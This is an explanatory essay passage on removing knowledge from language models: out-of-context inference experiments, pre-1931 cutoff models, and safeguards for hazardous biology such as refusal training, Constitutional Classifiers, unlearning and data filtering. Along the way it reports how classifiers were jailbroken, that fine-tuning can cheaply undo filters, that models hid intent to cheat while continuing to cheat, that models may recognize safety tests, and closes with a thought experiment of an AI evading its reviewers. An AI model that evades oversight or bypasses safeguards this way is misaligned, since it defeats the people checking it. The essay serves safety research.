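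*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) proposes a much stricter definition. A fact is gone only if the weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the fact been otherwise. For example, nothing in them should depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

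I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, *U(θ)* for the weights after unlearning and *Y* for the answer.

This definition also covers deduction. If Camila's child had been someone else, Wyatt might well have had a different father, and the model would have learned a different fact about him. So as long as the weights contain the fact about Wyatt's father, they contain information about Camila's child. To meet the standard, the developer would have to remove everything in the weights that makes the deleted fact more or less likely, including the surname that Wyatt shares with Camila's husband.

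## Conclusions pieced together from hints scattered in training data

Data filtering can remove every document that states a fact, but hints in the remaining documents may still let a model work it out.

A model might piece together a conclusion from hints scattered in its training data without writing down any steps, or it might manage this only when allowed to reason at length in writing. A model can have one of these abilities without the other.

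Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the first systematic test of whether models can infer a fact from hints scattered across their training data without writing out the reasoning. The training data never stated the fact they wanted the model to learn, whereas earlier work on out-of-context reasoning had given models the relevant facts outright. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces out-of-context reasoning to Berglund and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a model on statements, for example that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

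### A city known only by its distances

The researchers picked Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and replaced each name with a code such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, about 5,000 per city. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a named city at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model couldn't copy the location of a neighbor. The distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometers.

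One exact distance from a known city places the hidden city on a circle around it. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. It therefore takes several examples together to identify Paris.

After training, the researchers asked what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. Averaged over ten training runs, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities, but not which code belonged to which, would score 20%. The researchers also asked for a common food in the city, with four wrong options from neighboring countries. The model gave the right dish a probability of 57%, though this question requires getting from the city to its country and then to the food.

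Two features made the test easier. Every example began with a note that a GPS company had encoded real cities, which hinted that there was a city to find, and the cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when they had distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Silent inference seems to work best when the answer is something the model already knows well, and it may not know an obscure technical fact as well.

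### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks used the same approach with more abstract secrets. The table gives results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Weak on the exact bias, better on its direction |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, worse for complicated ones |
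| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model may need to combine. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. The natural rule is to guess 80% if the observed share of heads is above 75%. With *n* flips, that share typically varies by about 0.43/√n, and for the rule to be right 90% of the time, the distance of 0.05 to the cutoff must be about 1.28 times as large:

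0.05 ≈ 1.28 × 0.43 / √n, so n ≈ 122

No model reliably gave the right figure, and all were biased toward 80%. But the bias was stronger in models trained on the 80% coin, strong enough for the researchers to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights had evidently accumulated some information from well over a hundred separate examples.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both (they left out the functions task to save money). On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so the gain came from drawing or using the conclusion. But OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so size may not be the cause.

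Results also varied in ways that are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 correctly defined the function x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if it had learned only that the function adds something small. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that matter for safety.

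### Using a conclusion without being able to state it

In the city task, models were about as good at naming the city as at choosing its food. In other tasks, models were better at using what they had inferred than at stating it. The models in the mixture task predicted the functions' outputs almost perfectly, but were poor at picking the two functions from a list of five. GPT-4 bet sensibly on the biased coins and could tell them from fair ones, but was no better than GPT-3.5 at giving the exact bias.

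Part of the gap on coins arises because a good bet requires only the direction of the bias. The models also learned an exaggerated bias. After training on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time, so a wrong statement about the coin could accurately report what they had learned. Rescoring their answers against the learned bias raised GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-3.5's, which leaves open whether the models were reporting what they had learned.

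Sometimes a model can describe what it has learned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices that consistently favored the risky option, and in some circumstances the models then called themselves risky. But a developer can't count on this, because a model might fail a direct question about a conclusion filtered out of its training data and still use that conclusion in other answers.

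### The same evidence in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when given the city distances in its prompt, but still not as well as fine-tuned models.

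The comparison suggests that the fine-tuned models had formed their conclusions during training, since they would have struggled to work them out from remembered examples while answering. It doesn't show that evidence is generally more useful in training than in a prompt. The fine-tuned models had been trained on thousands of examples, although going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt barely helped. More importantly, the models weren't allowed to write out any reasoning, which helps with problems like working out a location from a list of distances.

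### Facts that stay separate

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found almost no silent inference. The researchers invented people with names such as BlissfulHarbor and fine-tuned models on facts about their birth years. Some facts gave a person's birth year, between 1991 and 2010, and others stated that two people were born in the same year. Once a model answered more than 90% of questions about these facts correctly, the researchers asked it for conclusions that combined two facts.

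The table shows results for Llama 2 13B. In the written condition, the researchers had trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering.

| Facts to combine | Guessing | Facts in training, silent | Facts in training, written | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years, to tell whether they match | 50% | 50.8% | 93.5% | 100% |
| One birth year and one "same year" link, to get another birth year | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 100% |
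| Two "same year" links, to tell whether a third holds | 50% | 50.5% | 52% | 89.3% |

When models had to combine the two facts without writing out their reasoning, they never scored meaningfully above guessing. Placing the facts next to each other in the training text added at most two percentage points. Training on worked examples that included both facts and the conclusion raised the scores only to 56%, 7.5% and 59.5%.

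A difference in what training rewards could plausibly explain the different results, though neither experiment tested this directly. In the city task, thousands of examples depend on the location of City 50337, and a model that treats it as Paris can predict all of them better. Hu's models could learn every fact perfectly without connecting any two people, so nothing in their training favored making the connection.

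A model may fail to infer a rule even when all its examples follow it. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in Nature, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

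### The cost of longer chains

With enough training, models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people linked by relations such as "instructor". They then tested the models on new questions that needed two, three or four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of Jennifer's instructor?"

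In the larger dataset, 20,000 practice questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on two-step questions. The same number gave only 2.5% on three-step questions and 2% on four-step questions. Three steps needed ten times as many practice questions, and four steps needed 100 times as many, or two million.

The cause was mostly the number of possible combinations. With 20 relations, there are 20² = 400 kinds of two-step question, 8,000 three-step and 160,000 four-step. When the researchers fixed the first two relations in every four-step question, the model learned the task from the original 20,000 questions. Teaching easier questions first also reduced the amount of training needed, but it still grew with each step. Longer chains also required more layers, because the model looked up one link after another as the text passed through them.

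These were tiny models trained on nothing else, so the figures don't transfer to large ones. But they suggest that a conclusion several steps away from the remaining documents is harder to reach without writing out the steps than one that thousands of documents point to directly.

### When writing helps

Written reasoning changed the outcome for only one of Hu's three problems. For that problem, the model needed two birth years, which it recalled correctly about 90% of the time and then compared. For the other two, it first had to recall who else was born in the same year as a given person, and it never named the right person. Hu and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A".

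When the facts were in the prompt, the same model solved almost everything. The difficulty was therefore in recalling the facts, and a user can avoid this by pasting them into the conversation or letting the model search for them.

Models larger than the 13-billion-parameter ones that Hu and colleagues tested can do far more with written reasoning. Open problems in mathematics are a natural test, since no training document can contain a solution that nobody has found. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance, in which the AI combined ideas from the existing literature and added some small abstractions of its own.

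### Recognizing a chatbot from its description

Hu's problems are deductions, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Abduction means choosing the explanation that best fits the observations, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could do this with explanations it knew only from training.

The researchers also reversed the Pangolin experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin, which replies in German; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model for its name.

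GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84% of the time after seeing at least one German reply. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and mini identified none of the three. Both models were better at describing the behavior they had just seen than at naming the chatbot it belonged to.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. A version that had first learned the chatbots' descriptions reached a 50% share of such words after four rounds, while one without the descriptions took seven. The first version also began to call itself Axolotl more often. That tendency peaked after the second round and then mostly declined, even as the model used more words that began with vowels. Later training may have overwritten the name, but anyone who asked only for the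 name would have thought the descriptions were losing their influence.

Imran and colleagues point out that a model could recognize a safety test by matching its input to a description in its training data. Filtering conversations from past tests out of that data would not prevent this if articles about the tests remained.

GPT-4o, from 2024, is the most capable model tested in any of these experiments on silent inference. It succeeded where GPT-4o mini failed, just as GPT-4 had done better than GPT-3.5. The weak results for older models are therefore poor evidence that current models can't make such inferences.

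### Models whose training data stops at a date

Developers can remove many conclusions from training data at once by using only text written before a certain year. Later discoveries are then missing, but many of their premises remain. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and checking whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915.

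Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with text from before 1900. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Hla gave the model observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, along with the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics texts. The experiment tested reasoning from evidence in the prompt. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version of the model, describes extra training in reasoning about such contradictions.

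In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a much larger model they built with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest checking whether such a model could arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or the photocopier, but report no result. They did test whether talkie could write programs in a modern computer language after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Its only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

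Keeping later knowledge out proved difficult because library records can give the wrong date and an old book may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove such text, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of Hla's model was also trained on some text from after 1900.

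The usual checks can miss these leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, asked whether a second world war was coming, answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its training data nevertheless included some information about the Second World War. Averages can also mislead. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how hard it is for various models to predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Later text was 41% harder to predict for talkie and 42% harder for Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is 2023. By that measure, talkie's cutoff looks about as clean as a modern model's, despite the leaks.

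A model could seem to rediscover something it had read if the answer leaked into its training data, and a failure may only mean that the model is weak. Poor scans make old text much less useful for training. In one comparison by Levine and colleagues, models trained on standard machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

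*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to suggest them and they don't follow from anything more basic. If so, a model would be less likely to reconstruct a founding idea removed from its training data than a removed theorem. But the argument rests on the history of one discovery, and the small historical models can't settle it.

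Larger historical models would be a fairer test, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the ones developers now want to withhold conclusions from.

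## Hazardous biology knowledge: refused, disrupted or never learned

Developers who filter training data today mostly worry about biology rather than physics. The same virology that helps one person develop a vaccine could help another make a virus more dangerous. Developers want to keep the dangerous knowledge out of their models' answers without losing the rest, and researchers have tried harder to break the methods for this in biology than in any other subject.

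Developers' four main tools are refusal training, separate filters, unlearning and data filtering. Circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning, disrupts how a finished model processes hazardous biology.

All four mostly suppress recorded facts rather than conclusions that a model reaches by itself. Researchers can see the difference by giving a model the missing facts and checking whether it can still use them.

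To avoid testing for real weapons knowledge, most researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of expert-written multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous material. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Refusals are also hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

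In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on questions about chemical weapons. A model with no protection beyond its own training refused only 14% of these prompts. The figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse a plain request.

Anyone with the model's weights can get past its refusals without a jailbreak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training at negligible cost.

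A jailbreak might make a harmful request look harmless to the model, or the model might still register the harm and answer anyway. The second possibility would mean that the model represents "harmful" separately from "refuse". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for the second possibility. They trained probes to detect harmful exchanges from the activations of the model writing the answer. On a set of recorded jailbreaks, the probes were about as robust as small language models fine-tuned for the same job.

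A probe that flags an exchange in which the model complies can't simply be detecting a decision to refuse. The model therefore contains some information related to harm even when it goes on to answer. But the probe may only be detecting the subject, such as toxic chemicals, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### A filter outside the model

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its filters. Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model generate example requests and answers from the list, then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

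The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but benefited from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

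That prototype, which withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, also refused many more requests than later versions did. The figures that make the method look practical come from an improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, which the researchers tested with automated attacks. With the filter, the system refused more than 95% of the jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The filter raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

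Cunningham and colleagues found weaknesses in this design. Because one classifier saw only the request and the other only the answer, attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two of them. Someone who gets past the filter this way gets worse help, though the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that a better attack might weaken the model less.

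The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the new one, a little under half the rate. But the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To save compute, the final version first checks every exchange with a probe on the model's own activations, which adds almost no compute because the model produces them anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more compute-intensive check. The filter therefore uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final version adds around 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no single strategy had produced answers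 to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The low average doesn't show whose requests are blocked. If one exchange in 1,000 were about virology and all the flags fell on those, the filter would stop half of them. Some flags are also correct, so fewer than 0.05% of exchanges are flagged by mistake.

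A filter like this protects only a model that the developer runs on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, as many companies do, users can run the model without the filter, so any protection has to be in the weights.

### Scrambling the subject inside the model

Several unlearning methods change a model's activations rather than its answers. One of the best known is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Developers choose a layer of the network and train the model to minimize

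average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

where *x* is a text on the forbidden subject, *M(x)* is the model's activations at that layer, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets its size. After training, any text about the subject produces roughly the same meaningless activations. A second term keeps the activations for other text close to what they were.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of circuit breaking that adds a small set of trainable weights at several layers. Training pushes the activations for forbidden text to a right angle to the original ones, without aiming for one particular direction, and preserves the activations for harmless text. This is meant to erase all linearly encoded information about the subject, which LEACE also targets. The researchers sometimes added latent adversarial training, which also teaches the model to withstand changes to its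 activations designed to bring the unwanted answers back.

Both methods start from a model that has already learned the subject. They can appear to destroy the knowledge or only to block the usual way of reaching it, depending on how researchers test the model.

### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using the biology questions from WMDP. It scored each model both on choosing an option and on writing its own answer.

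After unlearning with either RMU or negative preference optimization, which makes the unwanted answers less likely, the model picked a wrong option on an example question. A multiple-choice test would count that as successful forgetting. When the model had to write an answer, it produced nonsense. Someone who had never studied virology could still write a sentence about it, so the nonsense points to damage to the model's ability to respond, not just a missing fact.

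Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's other abilities. The model scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability after either method. But it did much worse after negative preference optimization than after RMU on tests that require following instructions and solving math problems in writing.

Forced-choice tests have the opposite bias for methods that train a model to say "I don't know". They make these methods look ineffective, because the models still pick many correct options. In written answers, the best of these methods suppressed the subject much more successfully, and the model's general ability stayed close to the original's. These methods are therefore a form of refusal training, and the correct choices are evidence that the knowledge is still there.

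The questions are also partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, nearly a third of the test, which left 868. They also made a second version that hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability.

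Guessable questions make a model seem to know a subject it doesn't know. One model trained on filtered data scored 49% on the 405 guessable questions and 35% on the rest.

### What comes back after further training

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to see whether suppressed biology knowledge returns after unrelated training. Models treated with circuit breaking quickly began to answer the biology questions again. Models that had never seen the relevant documents didn't improve after the same training, so the articles hadn't taught the missing biology.

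Fan and colleagues found that with many methods, the deleted knowledge partly returned after training on math problems, movie-review sentiment and sentence logic. Training on some of the deleted biology generally brought back more. RMU held up better than negative preference optimization after unrelated training, but worse after training on biology. A method that passes one of these tests may therefore fail the other.

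They also tried jailbreaks on the unlearned models. Negative preference optimization and similar methods resisted these better than RMU did. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a side effect of damage to the models' ability to write any answers. Extra training designed to make unlearning robust usually helped against both fine-tuning and jailbreaks, but one such method made the model noticeably worse at writing answers.

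### Models that never read the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on filtered text. Training used 550 billion tokens per model. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion came from a higher-quality mix with more science.

The filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it sent those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones the classifier rejected, which were 4.96% of that stage's documents. Even the setup that needed the most computation, with the classifier in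 both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation used for training.

In one evaluation, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests in the table. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
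|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model to guessing when the answer options were hidden, but the model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when they were shown. It may have learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions, or worked out some answers from the biology it still knew, as other models do from scattered hints. The unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

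General scores barely changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes mainly from one reading test. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, a narrower claim than no loss at all. Since most of the documents flagged in that evaluation were harmless, the filtered models may well have learned less ordinary biology too. Later experiments that measured neighboring subjects found a small loss.

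The models' resistance to retraining is the most important result. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any other safeguard tested, an improvement the researchers describe as more than tenfold.

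The financial barrier is much lower than that suggests. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing time, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect the data to be the harder part, since building the WMDP tests and document collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous documents would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting the data protects against an amateur with a rented computer but probably not against an expert group that already has the documents, although such a group would also have less need for the model.

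O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biological language to guess better.

Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without seeing any particular document.

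### The open-book test

A filtered model may lack a fact but still be able to use it when given it. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. An expert would know the answers, but anyone else would find the questions hard without the abstract and easy with it. The models answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it.

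Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, and also helped against prompts that contained worked examples and against direct interference with the activations. But no defense held when the researchers fine-tuned a model on hazardous biology and then gave it the abstract.

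Filtering removes premises but not the ability to reason from them. The model can still read a scientific abstract, because it learned how from millions of harmless documents. The test requires little reasoning, since the answers were easy to find in the abstract, so it doesn't show how well a filtered model could solve a problem that takes many steps. A more capable model would presumably infer more from the same passage.

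Circuit breaking makes the model worse at handling the subject, whether it learned the information in training or is given it in the prompt. Filtering the training data doesn't stop the model from using information in the prompt. But circuit breaking would also stop a doctor from getting a useful summary of a paper on a dangerous virus.

The gap matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may not add much. The gap can even be useful to developers that run their own models, because they can give trusted users a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. The model is then like the shopping assistant that receives the note about pregnancy only when the customer asks about skin cream.

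### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology intact. They filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document about vaccines in crops may contain only a sentence or two of medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

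At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead made the model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

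Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, so document filtering was barely harder to undo than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for filtering, but the two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of success, and O'Brien's team compared filtering with circuit breaking rather than RMU.

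These experiments also answer the objection that a filtered model can't refuse what is dangerous because it must first know what is dangerous. The researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

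Rathi and Radford think that a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, without understanding why the subject is off limits. Probes on the filtered models support this, since they could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all of medicine, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only one branch.

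### Proteins and viruses

Some models learn from huge collections of protein sequences instead of text and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers often publish the weights, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viruses, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the measured damage was in one family of viruses, and on some others the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Training on non-viral proteins evidently provides some of the knowledge needed to make predictions about viruses.

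Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Larger models took more work, but restoring even the largest cost only $47 to $79. The protein sequences are much easier to get than a collection of dangerous papers, so the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues count on gives less protection here.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data leaves the model without that knowledge for every user. A developer that wants a model with the knowledge for a vaccine laboratory and one without it for the public therefore has to train twice. It also has to label the training data correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors, cost and damage to data quality as the main difficulties.

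Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let a model learn biology but confined that knowledge to a reserved set of weights, which they set to zero after training. The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, where articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. Restoring the model's biology knowledge then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about the same as for data filtering (85 to 92 million) and seven times as much as for RMU (13 million). The method needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

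Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They gave each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language its own module. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. In contrast, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of an unlearning method's effect.

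Modules have a clear advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues measured how much of the unfiltered model's training it would take to match a model's predictions on a removed subject. When half of the training data had no labels, matching the filtered model took 85% of that training, so the filtered model had learned most of the subject anyway. Matching the model with modules took 60%. Once a module has specialized in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabeled virology texts too.

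Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general language skills help a model predict text on any subject. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone with a real task. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used modules in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Deleting a fact that follows from many others raises the same difficulty.

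### The four treatments compared

The results in this table come from different models, questions and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Treatment | Cost | Rewording and jailbreaks | Further training | Information supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Some harmless requests refused | Weak: 14% of jailbreaks refused in one test | Weak: a few hundred steps can undo it | The model can use it whenever it doesn't refuse |
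| Separate filter | 0.05% of traffic flagged and roughly 1% more computing in the latest version | Strong, though experts broke an earlier version | No protection once the weights are public | The model can use it, but the filter can block the answer |
| Unlearning or circuit breaking | Little loss on multiple-choice tests, sometimes a large one in written answers | Varies by method | Weak: much can return even after unrelated training | Circuit breaking largely blocks its use |
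| Data filtering | Under 1% more computing in training and a small loss in neighboring subjects | Strong where the model lacks the facts | Strongest of the four, but under $100 of computing can undo it if the attacker has the data | The model can use it |

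## The thought experiment of an AI trained not to think about deception

Developers can find most hazardous biology with a list of technical terms because the field has its own vocabulary, but no such list exists for the thoughts that lead to deception. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines an AI whose developers have trained it against every hint of deception. The AI still ends up evading its human reviewers.

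Soares was responding to researchers at leading AI companies who seemed to think that such training had a decent chance of working. Two difficulties were already well known. Developers may be unable to see deceptive thoughts, and so can train only against deceptive output. If they train against the thoughts they can see, the AI may learn to have them in a form nobody can read. For example, when researchers have penalized models for writing down an intention to cheat, some models have stopped writing it down and kept cheating. Soares's story is about a problem that would remain even if training gave the AI an internal block on deceptive thoughts that worked.

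### The delays at the laboratory

The AI is helping to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology lab run by people. They read long or unusual instructions before starting work and sometimes discard them. Training has left the AI with a block that shuts down any thought that leads toward deceiving these people. Even the thought that they review its instructions sets off the block.

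The AI has prepared its longest instructions yet. Before sending them, it simplifies the plan and looks for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well. It finds that the lab takes disproportionately longer to start when instructions are longer. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new batch will lock up the lab for 200 years.

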